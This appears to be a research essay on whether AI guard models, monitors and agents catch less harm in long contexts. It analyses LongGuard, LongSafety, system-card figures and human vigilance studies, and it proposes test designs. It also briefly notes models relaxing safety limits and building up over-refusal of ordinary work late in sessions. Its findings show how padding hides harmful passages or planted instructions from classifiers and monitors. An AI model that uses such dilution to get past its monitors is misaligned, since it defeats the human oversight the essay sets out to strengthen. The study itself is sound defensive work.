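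To test whether length or subject matter was responsible, Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models 400 of the instructions with three kinds of text of equal length: random words, documents on a different risky subject, and the original documents. All four models were least safe with the original documents. Random words and documents on the other subject had similar effects. The kind of text made more difference for the GPT-4o models than for the Llama models.

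Another experiment varied the length of the text, using 200 instructions whose documents ran to more than 8,000 words. For each length, the most relevant paragraphs were kept. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and changed little after that, which suggests that the subject of the text affected them more than its length. The experiment does not fully separate the effects of subject and length, because each added paragraph was less relevant than those already there.

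These results concern a different problem from benign padding, because a document about the same risky subject as the request changes what the request appears to be about. A few thousand words were enough to do this. A general loss of ability is an unlikely cause at that length, since the agents in the AgentHarm tests mostly kept working in much longer contexts. The bookkeeper's invoices are closer to unrelated text, so the overall *LongSafety* scores would predict that session poorly. The benchmark also has no harmless instructions, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate or d' from it.

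### Developers' figures for long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could be less reliable in long interactions, but gave no figures. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new test of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail them. The company estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. It also reported that the October version of GPT-5 was safer in this test than the earlier version and remained more reliable as conversations grew longer.

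OpenAI's May 2026 update concerned conversations in which earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the 50% might mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Because the evidence of risk is in the earlier messages, doing well on these tests requires connecting clues across a conversation, which is a different skill from noticing an openly harmful request after hours of harmless work.

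OpenAI's evidence on agents is mostly descriptive. The company trained its long-running models to remember instructions, and the resulting model "remained aligned through longer rollouts" (longer stretches of independent work). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as harder to manipulate than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer stretches of work. The card's multi-turn results show how performance changes with the number of attempts an adversary makes, not with context length.

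Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, comes closer to comparing results by conversation length. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. The card reports how often the model responded safely to a single message and how often it behaved appropriately throughout a conversation with a simulated user. The last column shows results with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat site added, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message.

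| Subject | Single message | Whole conversation | Whole conversation, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |

Much of the gap between 99.3% and 60% could have causes other than fading. The simulated users try to steer the model towards harm, so later messages are harder. One bad reply also fails the whole conversation. A model with a constant 95% chance of handling each message well would get through ten messages without a mistake only 60% of the time. To show fading, we would need the failure rate at each turn, with messages of similar difficulty. The 60% is also uncertain by 14 points in either direction.

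Anthropic's reviewers did see something more like fading when they read the conversations. The model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and Anthropic lists maintaining a safety judgment through a long conversation as an area for improvement. The reviewers also saw the model help before it had established what the user wanted. That can happen at the start of a conversation, so fading isn't needed to explain it.

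The AgentHarm padding tests covered no Claude models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes "caution that builds up" among the behaviours it covers. If that caution makes the model refuse ordinary work late in a session, a test that counts only refusals of harmful requests would record the caution as an improvement.

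## Testing whether guard models and monitors miss more in long text

A guard model is easier to test for fading than an agent. It only labels an input safe or unsafe and has no long task to lose track of, so a tester can give it harmful and harmless items at every length and calculate d' and c. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published the hit and clearance rates needed for this in *LongGuard*, a test of 13 guard models.

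### How the test lengthens an input

Chen and colleagues took short passages from 17 public benchmarks that had already labelled them safe or unsafe. Some passages are users' prompts, and others are a prompt with the model's response. The researchers added Wikipedia text around each passage until the input reached one of eight lengths, which double from 256 words to 32,768. A 100-word passage takes up 39% of the shortest input and 0.3% of the longest. The bookkeeper's backdating request takes up 0.04% of its session, so it is more diluted than most of the passages in this test.

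To keep harmful content out of the filler, the researchers had several guard models score every piece of Wikipedia text and dropped any piece that any model flagged. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also leaves filler that guard models find unusually harmless, which might bias their verdicts towards "safe" more than ordinary text would.

Each length has 2,200 harmful inputs and 1,600 harmless ones, so chance should move a rate by only two or three points. Harmful inputs do not become rarer as length grows, and a guard model judges each input separately, so neither rarity nor time on task can explain a decline.

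Two of the models, Qwen3Guard-Gen and Qwen3Guard-Stream, can also return "controversial". Chen and colleagues score each of them twice, counting "controversial" as an alarm in the strict setting and as a clearance in the loose setting, which brings the number of configurations to 15.

### Hits fall, and so do most false alarms

The mean hit rate fell from 73% at 256 words to 23% at 32,768. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's rate fell the least, by 15 percentage points, and WildGuard's fell the most, from 86% to 0.1%. More than half of LlamaGuard3's total drop had occurred by 1,024 words, while PolyGuard still caught 87% of harmful passages at 4,096 words.

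The share of harmless items correctly cleared hardly changed on average. The paper's text reports a 1.3-point drop, but the rows of its table average to a 1.3-point rise. Either way, detection of harmful items fell while false alarms stayed about level, as dilution predicts.

That flat average combines two groups that moved in opposite directions. Four configurations correctly cleared fewer harmless items in long text than in short, which Chen and colleagues attribute to answers their scoring could not read. The other 11 cleared more. Their mean false-alarm rate fell from 13% to 5%, while their mean hit rate fell from 71% to 21%. A higher threshold could explain why both rates fell.

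Chen and colleagues do not report d' or c, so the values below are calculated from their published rates at 256 and 32,768 words using the standard formulas.

| Guard model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% → 14.5% | 7.9% → 1.8% | 1.83 → 1.05 | 0.50 → 1.58 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% → 33.5% | 15.3% → 4.8% | 2.19 → 1.24 | −0.07 → 1.05 |
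| Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict) | 84.6% → 18.4% | 21.5% → 4.8% | 1.81 → 0.76 | −0.11 → 1.28 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% → 50.3% | 32.8% → 22.2% | 1.84 → 0.77 | −0.48 → 0.38 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83.0% → 32.4% | 10.6% → 5.4% | 2.20 → 1.15 | 0.15 → 1.03 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% → 68.9% | 18.9% → 20.1% | 1.87 → 1.33 | −0.05 → 0.17 |

In all six rows, d' falls and c rises. Dilution alone can raise c, so the rise is weak evidence of a higher threshold. The fall in d' looks like a loss of sensitivity, but unequal variances could also cause it.

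### Whether a higher threshold could explain the misses

If longer text only raised a guard model's threshold, its results for short and long text would lie on the same ROC curve. If the evidence is normally distributed, that curve becomes a straight line when the true and false positive rates are converted to z-scores.

For LlamaGuard3, the z-score of the hit rate fell by 1.47 between the shortest and longest inputs, and the z-score of the false-alarm rate fell by 0.69. A line through the two points has a slope of 2.1, so a change of threshold alone could explain both drops only if the evidence from harmless items varied about twice as widely as the evidence from harmful ones. The slope would have to be 2.5 for Qwen3Guard-Gen and about 4 for PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard. A change of threshold alone can't explain the result for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, because it would move hits and false alarms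 in the same direction, and this model's hits fell while its false alarms rose slightly.

The strict and loose settings of the Qwen3Guard models give two points on the curve at each text length, enough to measure its actual slope. For Qwen3Guard-Gen, the slope is 1.3 in both short and long text, well below the 2.5 that a change in threshold alone would require.

A direct comparison of Qwen3Guard-Gen's settings leads to the same conclusion without any assumption about bell curves. In short text, the loose setting caught 57% of harmful passages with 3.6% false alarms. In long text, the strict setting caught 33% with 4.8% false alarms. The long-text result is worse on both counts, so the model is worse at telling harmful passages from harmless ones in long text, regardless of its threshold. In short text, a threshold that gave 4.8% false alarms would catch about 63% of harmful passages.

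For Qwen3Guard-Stream, by contrast, the slope between its two settings is 2.1 at both lengths, and the slope from its short result to its long one is 2.2. All four points lie almost on a single line, so a higher threshold could account for nearly all its misses. The standard formula still shows d' falling by more than half, which is the error that unequal variances can cause.

LlamaGuard3 has only one setting, so we cannot tell from these data whether its true slope is closer to 1.3 or 2.1. A change of threshold alone is a poor explanation for the PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard results, because neither Qwen3Guard model has a slope near 4.

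The drop in false alarms could come from a higher threshold, but it could also come from dilution. Several of the source benchmarks contain innocent requests that sound dangerous, which is why guard models flag some of them in short text. Harmless filler would dilute the alarming phrase in such a request just as it dilutes a harmful passage, so the false alarm would disappear even if the threshold stayed the same.

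### When the guard's answer is unreadable

At 32,768 words, 40% of WildGuard's answers and 36% of NemotronGuardV3's did not follow the required format. The rate was about 7% for both NemotronGuardV2 and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, and below 0.3% for the rest. Producing a valid label is a separate task from detecting harm, so these failures suggest a general loss of ability.

Chen and colleagues count every unreadable answer as wrong, so it becomes a miss on a harmful item and a false alarm on a harmless one. A deployed system cannot do this because it has no labels showing which items are harmful. It has to apply one rule to all unreadable answers, such as blocking the input or letting it through.

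WildGuard's results in long text depend heavily on how the operator handles unreadable answers. Its published rates are 0.1% hits and 43% false alarms, but there were enough unreadable answers to account for all the false alarms, so these rates don't establish that it flags harmless text more often than harmful text. If the operator lets inputs with unreadable answers through, WildGuard catches almost nothing. Blocking them stops roughly two inputs in five, with little sign that the guard model is separating harmful inputs from harmless ones.

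GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's decline may also be smaller than it looks. The paper's scoring gives it a d' of 1.33 at 32,768 words. If its unreadable answers were equally common on harmful and harmless items, and very rare in short text, that d' would be 1.53 with software that blocked inputs that got unreadable answers, or 1.59 with software that let them through. The scoring would then account for between a third and a half of the apparent loss of sensitivity.

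The hit rate alone can be badly misleading here. In a separate test on long prompts that were all harmful, YuFeng-XGuard flagged only 11%, but 88% of its answers were unreadable. Someone who saw only the hit rate might lower the threshold, when the problem to fix is the guard model's failure to follow its output format.

### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler makes the input longer and the harmful share smaller, so the main test cannot show which change causes the extra misses. The control that repeats the harmful passage keeps the input just as long without diluting the harmful content.

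| | 256 words | 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage in harmless filler | 76% | 25% | 51 points |
| Harmful passage repeated | 85% | 68% | 18 points |

These hit rates are averages over the 13 models, with both Qwen3Guard models at their strict setting. When the input is harmful from beginning to end, length alone lowers the hit rate by 18 points, about a third of the total fall. Harmless filler lowers it by another 33 points, so dilution has a larger effect than length. Chen and colleagues suggest that limits on the models' context windows contribute to the drop from length.

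In the main test, the guard models also caught fewer harmful prompts when the harmful passage made up a smaller share of the input. They caught 74% when it made up at least half and 32% when it made up less than 0.5%. In a separate analysis of six of the guard models, their attention to the harmful passage shrank as the amount of filler grew.

A weakness of the control is that it contains no harmless items. A guard model might flag a text just because repeating one passage hundreds of times looks strange, so part of the 68% may be a reaction to the repetition. Repeating harmless passages in the same way would show how often this happens.

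Short inputs offer another way to separate the two causes. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document to redirect the model that reads it. Each detector scored the same planted text by itself and inside a contract. Of the passages a detector flagged in isolation, it flagged as few as 2% inside a contract. Length is unlikely to explain these misses, because the detectors process only 512 tokens at a time, which is a few hundred words.

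The same test shows why harmless comparison items matter. One detector flagged 54% of the contracts that contained planted instructions, but it also flagged about 36% of the same contracts when the inserted text was harmless. That gives a d' of only about 0.5, so much of the detector's apparent success was a reaction to the insertion itself.

General-purpose models show dilution too. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three of them to pick out harmful sentences from a numbered list. With the number of harmful sentences fixed, recall fell as the number of harmless ones grew.

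### What the harmless text contributes

Harmless filler takes up space and may also make the guard model more likely to classify the whole input as harmless. Repeating the harmful passage removes both effects, so this control cannot separate them.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) offers a way to separate them by comparing a coherent document with meaningless padding of equal length. Surrounding a planted instruction with an ordinary document lowered the score it got from one prompt-injection detector, ProtectAI-v2, while meaningless padding raised the score. The instruction made up the same share of the text in both cases, so its share cannot explain the difference. The finding comes from this detector alone, because the other, Prompt-Guard-2, scored the instruction near zero whatever surrounded it. Still, it gives another reason to distrust tests that pad only with random tokens.

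*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shift towards "safe" in five guard models. The models classified 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed the verdict on 11% of the queries, and 72% of those changes turned a correct alarm into a miss. On 1,569 harmless queries, most changes were also towards "safe", which here corrected false alarms. Hits and false alarms both fell, as they would with a higher threshold for flagging.

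A single passage caused most of the changes, and adding more, up to ten, had little further effect. She and her colleagues conclude that length is probably not the main reason for the unstable verdicts. *LongGuard* did find a steady decline, but it tested text up to 16 times as long as ten of these passages, which come to perhaps two thousand words. In two of the guard models, though, new misses made up a larger share of the changed verdicts as the number of passages rose from one to ten, growing from 50% to 75% in Llama Guard 3 and from 55% to 95% in Llama Guard 4.

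A threshold-like shift in the first few hundred words and a loss of sensitivity over the thousands that follow could both be real. She and colleagues compared verdicts before and after the change but did not calculate d', so their results do not rule out some loss of sensitivity as well.

Chen and colleagues repeated their test with other kinds of filler, using six of the guard models.

| Filler | Hit rate at 256 words | Hit rate at 32,768 words |
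|---|---|---|
| Chat conversations | 69% | 27% |
| Computer code | 84% | 49% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 72% | 39% |

The decline appears with all three fillers, so it is not limited to English encyclopedia articles or to text that guard models had screened. The harmful passages were the same in each filler, but the guard models caught far fewer of them among chat conversations than among code. Each figure is based on only 50 harmful passages, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The conversation results are the worst of the three, and they are the relevant ones for testing a check on a chat service.

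The subject of the filler mattered less. Guard models caught 2 to 4 percentage points more harmful passages when the Wikipedia text covered a related subject than when it was random. In the *LongSafety* tests, by contrast, documents on the same risky subject as the instruction made chatbots' answers less safe. Nobody had screened those documents, whereas the *LongGuard* filler had passed every guard model in the screening panel.

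Position affected hit rates more than subject did. For harmful prompts, hit rates were higher with the passage at either end of the input than in between, and the gap widened from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. A tester who always puts the harmful item in the same place could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate the decline. Testers can avoid this by spreading the items across positions and reporting each position separately.

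### Monitors that read whole records

A monitor may have to read records many times longer than anything in *LongGuard*. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger) found that three frontier models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of benign activity than in the original records. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) found that only two of seven monitors became less accurate as records grew from 2 to 64 turns, but those two lost up to 39 points. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found that monitors could grow more suspicious of harmless records as length increased, until their average scores no longer separated these records from harmful ones.

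The first finding is a ratio of misses, which is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A monitor whose miss rate rises thirtyfold from 1% ends at 30%, while one whose miss rate doubles from 20% ends at 40%, so the monitor with the smaller ratio can end up worse. The researchers adjusted each monitor's instructions to keep its false-alarm rate on clean records below 2%, but they did not measure that rate precisely, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise in misses comes from lower sensitivity and how much from a higher threshold. Newer models have since replaced all three that they tested.

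Xu's monitors each received the record of a second run of the same work and an explicit rule for comparing the two, which is more help than monitors usually get. Without that help they performed at chance at every length, because a single record did not contain enough information. The experiment therefore tested how well a model applies a known rule to a long record, which is easier than noticing an unexpected kind of harm. The average result is also misleading, because mean accuracy declined smoothly with length but no single monitor's accuracy did. Two monitors collapsed, while the other five stayed level or improved. The two that collapsed had been nearly perfect on short records, so a test on short records would not have identified them.

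As the text grew, most of the guard models tended to call everything safe, while the monitors that Yang and colleagues tested came to rate everything as suspicious. Lowering the threshold would make such a monitor worse, because it already scores harmless records as high as harmful ones.

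## Checking for an effect of time on task

The guard models in *LongGuard* judged each input in a fresh context, so they had spent no time on task when they missed harm in long text. An agent near the end of a long session has earlier work in its context, as does a monitor that judges one item after another in the same context. How often they miss harm might depend on how much work came before. Psychologists have looked for this effect in people since the 1940s. People often miss more as a watch goes on, but psychologists still disagree about why, and some studies of people doing their real jobs found no rise in misses.

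### Mackworth's clock

N. H. Mackworth began his research in 1943 with a commission to find out why British radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his laboratory task, observers watched a clock hand move in small steps for up to two hours and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* puts the rate at about 12 double jumps per half-hour. If the hand moved once a second, about one movement in 150 was a double jump.

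Detection fell after the first half-hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes at a time. Klein and Feltmate reproduce three early curves from different laboratories that show the usual size of the fall. In one, detection drops from about 85% of signals to 75% within two hours. In the other two, it drops from roughly 70% to just over 50% in the same period. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes that the fall can begin within five minutes in demanding tasks.

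Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

### What declines during a watch

In 1963, two teams applied signal detection theory to the problem and reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers required more evidence before reporting a signal as the watch went on, but did not lose sensitivity (d'). J. Mackworth and Taylor found that d' fell. Klein and Feltmate point out that Broadbent and Gregory's observers did not detect fewer signals over time, so that experiment had no decrement to explain.

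The two teams had also used very different tasks, and Parasuraman later argued that the task determines the result. He proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly, at least one every 2.5 seconds or so, and the observer must compare each event with a standard held in memory. To test this, he had some listeners detect a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which requires no memory of earlier sounds. Others had to notice when a repeated tone was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember its usual loudness. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms fell in both tasks at both speeds, as they would with a rising criterion. Only the listeners who judged loudness at the faster speed also lost sensitivity.

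A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues made the loss of sensitivity look much more common. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of the 138 experimental conditions it covered, which came from 42 studies. The average effect was largest in seven conditions with slow events and no memory requirement, where Parasuraman's account predicts no loss.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged this evidence in 2016. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that observers hardly ever raise a false alarm. If an observer's criterion rises, hits can fall but false alarms barely can, so the change in criterion shows up as a loss of sensitivity in the standard formula.

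Suppose an observer has a true d' of 3.5 throughout a watch but becomes more cautious, so that the hit rate falls from 69% to 50% and the true false-alarm rate falls from 0.13% to 0.02%. With only 100 harmless items in each half of the watch, the observer will probably raise no false alarms in either half, and the log-linear correction will assign both halves a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The measured d' then falls from 3.1 to 2.6, although the observer's ability hasn't changed.

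To test the argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For some participants, they included a few lures, words for animals without four legs, which caused enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers analyzed only responses to targets and lures, the criterion still rose over time, but sensitivity no longer fell.

Fraulini et al. (2017) published a reply disputing the theory and methods behind this challenge. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the literature, and they reject the idea that sensitivity never falls. But they accept that either very low false-alarm rates or periods of inattention can make sensitivity appear to fall when it has not.

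### Separating lapses from the other two causes

During a lapse of attention, an observer responds to nothing, which lowers both hits and false alarms. The hit rate and false-alarm rate alone are not enough to separate the effects of lapses, a changed criterion and a loss of sensitivity. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated them by varying how obvious the signals were and plotting the detection rate against signal strength. The table illustrates the method with invented figures for a judge of harmful text.

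| | Harmless items flagged | Borderline harm flagged | Blatant harm flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Later, with a higher threshold | 0.5% | 31% | 97% |
| Later, with evidence 50% noisier | 9% | 50% | 94% |
| Later, with lapses on a fifth of items | 1.6% | 40% | 79% |

A higher threshold makes the judge miss mostly borderline items. Of the three changes, only lapses make the judge miss a lot of blatant harm, because a judge who isn't paying attention is as likely to miss blatant harm as subtle harm.

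McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last parts of a visual task done by 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* applied the method to data from 553 people doing a different task and found a higher criterion and more lapses, but no loss of sensitivity. It suggests that McCarley and Yamani's participants lost sensitivity because their memory of the standard faded, which is close to Parasuraman's idea. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* tested 356 people at 40 judgments a minute, in conditions chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity, and found decisive evidence against it.

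The standard measure, d', still shows losses, though. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, d' fell substantially over 18 minutes, but fell less when people received feedback. It was calculated only from hits and false alarms, so lapses may account for part of the fall.

One of these experiments is closer to a language model's work than the others because people had to judge symbols instead of faint signals. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked 180 people to imagine guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds, the participants saw four three-digit numbers and had to decide whether the numbers came from normal activity, which averaged 490, or from an attack, which averaged 510. One display in five showed an attack.

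Over 12 minutes, the hit rate fell by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The researchers then fitted a model in which a person either judges the numbers or lapses and guesses. Estimated lapses rose from 5% to 7% of displays, and participants became less likely to guess "attack" when they lapsed. But they also estimated the average more accurately, which partly offset the effect of these changes on the hit rate. The hit rate can therefore stay stable while some parts of performance get worse and others improve.

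### Rival explanations of the human decline

The most popular explanation, called resource depletion, is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource. This theory predicts that sensitivity falls more in harder tasks and recovers after rest. Wohleber et al. (2019) cite the 1995 meta-analysis in its support, which found that sensitivity fell further in harder tasks. The evidence against a loss of sensitivity counts against the theory, as does Mackworth's telephone call, which restored performance without giving the observer a rest. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) also criticises the theory as qualitative and vague at best, which makes it hard to test.

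According to mind-wandering theories, people's capacity for attention stays the same, but they gradually lose control of where they direct it or choose to think about something else. These theories predict more lapses as the watch goes on, and a quick recovery when something brings attention back to the task. The rise in lapses and the effect of the telephone call both fit. In a related theory, attention becomes more unpleasant to sustain, and people weigh that unpleasantness against what they gain from doing well. Higher stakes should then keep performance up. Mackworth's appeals for attentiveness didn't help, but they gave observers nothing more to gain.

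Another explanation for the decline is that people are learning how rare the signals are. They begin by expecting too many, respond too often, and cut back until their responses are about as frequent as the signals. The decline would then be an effect of the signals' rarity, which people take time to learn, rather than of time on task itself. Klein and Feltmate report that Craig found strong support for this explanation in a reanalysis of 30 studies. If it is right, hits and false alarms should fall together, and observers who already know the true rate should show little decline.

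These explanations are compatible, and Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to act at once, in proportions that vary with the task. In *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task*, for example, detection clearly fell, and in the best-fitting model the fall came from a higher criterion, more lapses and a change in how people guessed.

### Evidence from airports and breast screening

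People in a laboratory know that missing a signal will harm nobody. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 papers on the vigilance decrement in a medical database but found only four earlier studies of people doing their real jobs. Of the two on radar, a brief wartime report found that detection of submarines fell after 30 minutes and detection of aircraft after 45, while a later study of 16 operators found no fall.

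The third study took place at an international airport, where screeners usually worked for 20 minutes at a time. One group kept to this limit, while the other could stop whenever they liked, up to 60 minutes. Both groups caught the same share of the simulated threats inserted among the X-ray images. The study had only 22 screeners, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Performance also declined over time when the workload was high. Still, the results give little support for a strict 20-minute limit at ordinary workloads.

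The largest body of evidence comes from breast screening in England, where two readers independently examine each woman's mammograms. They usually work through a batch in the same order, so if attention flags towards the end, both readers will be least attentive for the same women. A trial that began in 2012 and covered about 1.2 million women tested having the second reader take the batch in reverse order. If readers were missing more cancers late in a batch, this should have increased the number the pair found, but it made no difference.

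That result doesn't rule out a decline in longer sessions. According to the trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, a batch contains mammograms from 30 to 50 women and readers average two women a minute, so a batch takes about 15 to 25 minutes. But many readers go straight on to the next batch. In 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the recorded time of each decision to follow 360 readers through mammograms from up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more.

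| | Start of session | 100th woman | 200th woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.66% | 3.69% | 3.24% |
| Average time per woman | 73.7 seconds | 60.6 seconds | 55.1 seconds |

The readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in the number of cancers they found. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute this to a stricter criterion, with d' unchanged. Recalls fell whether readers took the batch forwards or backwards, so more suspicious-looking cases at the start of the batch cannot explain the fall.

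The study found no significant change in the odds of detecting a cancer, but its results don't rule out a decline. The odds were multiplied by 0.998 for every five additional women (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 women, that compounds to a fall in the odds of about 4%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise.

In Norway, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* examined readings of 610,104 women by 148 radiologists. Over the first 100 women, detected cancers fell by 5% and false alarms by 19%. In the English study, detected cancers fell by about 4% over the same stretch, and all recalls, most of which are false alarms, fell by about 21%. The two studies reach different conclusions about vigilance, but their measurements are very similar. Both are consistent with a rising criterion, which prevents many false alarms but may cause radiologists to miss a few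 cancers.

Mammography also lacks some of the features that make Mackworth's task difficult. The image stays on the screen, and readers set their own pace and take breaks when they choose. By 1971, Broadbent had concluded that detection does not decline when signals remain visible. A model's input also stays available to it, so the breast-screening studies are a better guide to how a model will behave than the clock experiment.

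### Whether a model can have time on task

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change with ordinary use, so a guard model that receives every message in a fresh context cannot get worse just from running for hours. If its hit rate still falls between morning and evening by more than chance would explain, either the messages have changed or someone has changed the model or the software around it. Resending the morning's messages in the evening would show which.

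When a model works through many items in one context, the earlier items and its answers to them remain in the context and can affect later verdicts. The expectancy explanation therefore has a plausible counterpart in models, since a long run of "safe" verdicts could make another one more likely. Depletion has no obvious counterpart, because nothing in the weights gets used up. The explanation that effort comes to seem less worthwhile over time has no obvious counterpart either. Mind-wandering has at best a loose counterpart, if irrelevant text draws the model's processing away from the item it should be judging.

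A model's decline counts as an effect of time on task only if it depends on how many items the model has already judged, with other factors held constant. These factors include the harmful share of the input, the position of the test item, the pattern of earlier verdicts and the total length of the input. Length has to be held constant because guard models miss more in long inputs, even when those inputs consist entirely of a repeated harmful passage.

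Suppose a monitor checks expense claims one at a time in a single conversation. A tester could place the same claim at the end of three contexts, each 20,000 words long.

| Version | Text before the test claim |
|---|---|
| Few judgments | 20 claims of about 1,000 words, each followed by a verdict |
| Many judgments | 200 claims of about 100 words, each followed by a verdict |
| Reading only | The same 200 short claims as background material, with no verdicts |

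The tester writes the earlier verdicts instead of the model. This ensures that in both of the first two versions, one claim in ten is fraudulent and flagged, and the last few verdicts are identical. The fraudulent claims should take up the same share of the text in all three versions. The final claim is fraudulent in half the runs and a matched honest claim in the other half.

If the monitor does worse after 200 judgments than after 20, the number of judgments may be the cause. The third version, in which the model only reads the 200 claims, helps to check this. If the monitor does just as badly there, the cause is more likely to be the many short documents than the act of judging them.

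Even with the same proportion of alarms, a longer history is stronger evidence about how common fraud is, because 200 judgments contain 20 alarms while 20 judgments contain only two. Testing several lengths would help to separate the effect of this extra evidence from a gradual decline. In one experiment on models, 5 earlier turns biased verdicts as much as 50 did. Since the bias stopped growing so early, it doesn't look like fatigue.

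The final claims should range from blatant fraud to borderline cases, as in McCarley and Yamani's method. If the monitor begins to miss blatant fraud at a steady rate but still catches many borderline cases, its errors resemble a human observer's lapses, and the tester should look for unreadable or off-topic answers. If it misses mainly borderline cases and also raises fewer false alarms, a higher threshold is more likely. Scripted verdicts can differ from a model's own, so the tester should also run the monitor on its own verdicts before relying on the result.

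### What "cognitive fatigue" measures in a model

*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* measures a different kind of decline, which happens while a model writes a single answer. Its Fatigue Index combines three signals, each converted to a penalty between 0 and 1:

Fatigue Index = 0.40 × attention penalty + 0.35 × entropy penalty + 0.25 × drift penalty

The attention penalty rises as the model attends less to the opening of the prompt. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens, and its penalty applies when the model is unusually certain or uncertain. Drift is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt.

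The researchers calculated the index for nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Most of the results come from one of these, OPT-2.7B, which produced 27,405 answers to questions from three public datasets. Text with a higher index tended to be more repetitive, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.86. On one dataset, the index also distinguished the most repetitive quarter of answers from the rest very well, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.98.

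This is good evidence that the index detects repetition, but much weaker evidence of anything like fatigue. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it lowers entropy, which is already part of the index. Entropy alone had an area of about 0.95. Attention to the prompt, which has the largest weight in the index, did worse than chance on its own, with an area of 0.31.

The timing also doesn't fit fatigue. The answers were at most 120 tokens long, and the index rose sharply within the first five. When the researchers lengthened the prompt with neutral filler, attention to the prompt's opening was close to zero from the start of the answer. The model had not yet generated any text, so this is an effect of input length. The paper calls "cognitive fatigue" an analogy and warns against taking it literally.

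The experiments also did not measure whether a model detects harm. The closest observation was that Llama-2-13B-Chat fell into stock refusals, a pattern the researchers call "safety fatigue". A check that refuses everything fails in the opposite way from one that fades. If tests showed that the index predicted missed harm, it could still be useful for an agent or a monitor that writes long passages of reasoning before it acts. It would be much less useful for a guard model that answers with a single word, because the answer is too short to drift.

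## Why human searchers miss rare targets

In a vigilance experiment the signals are rare and the watch is long, so either the rarity or the length could explain why people miss them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner separated the two in a search experiment, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by changing how often a target appeared while keeping the task the same. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage, and each picture stayed on the screen until they answered. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

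Researchers have since found the same effect with letters, road hazards, moving displays, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). The frequency of each kind of target seems to matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes Mitroff and Biggs's study of a game in which players looked for 78 prohibited items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may account for part of the gap.

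### Fewer alarms of both kinds

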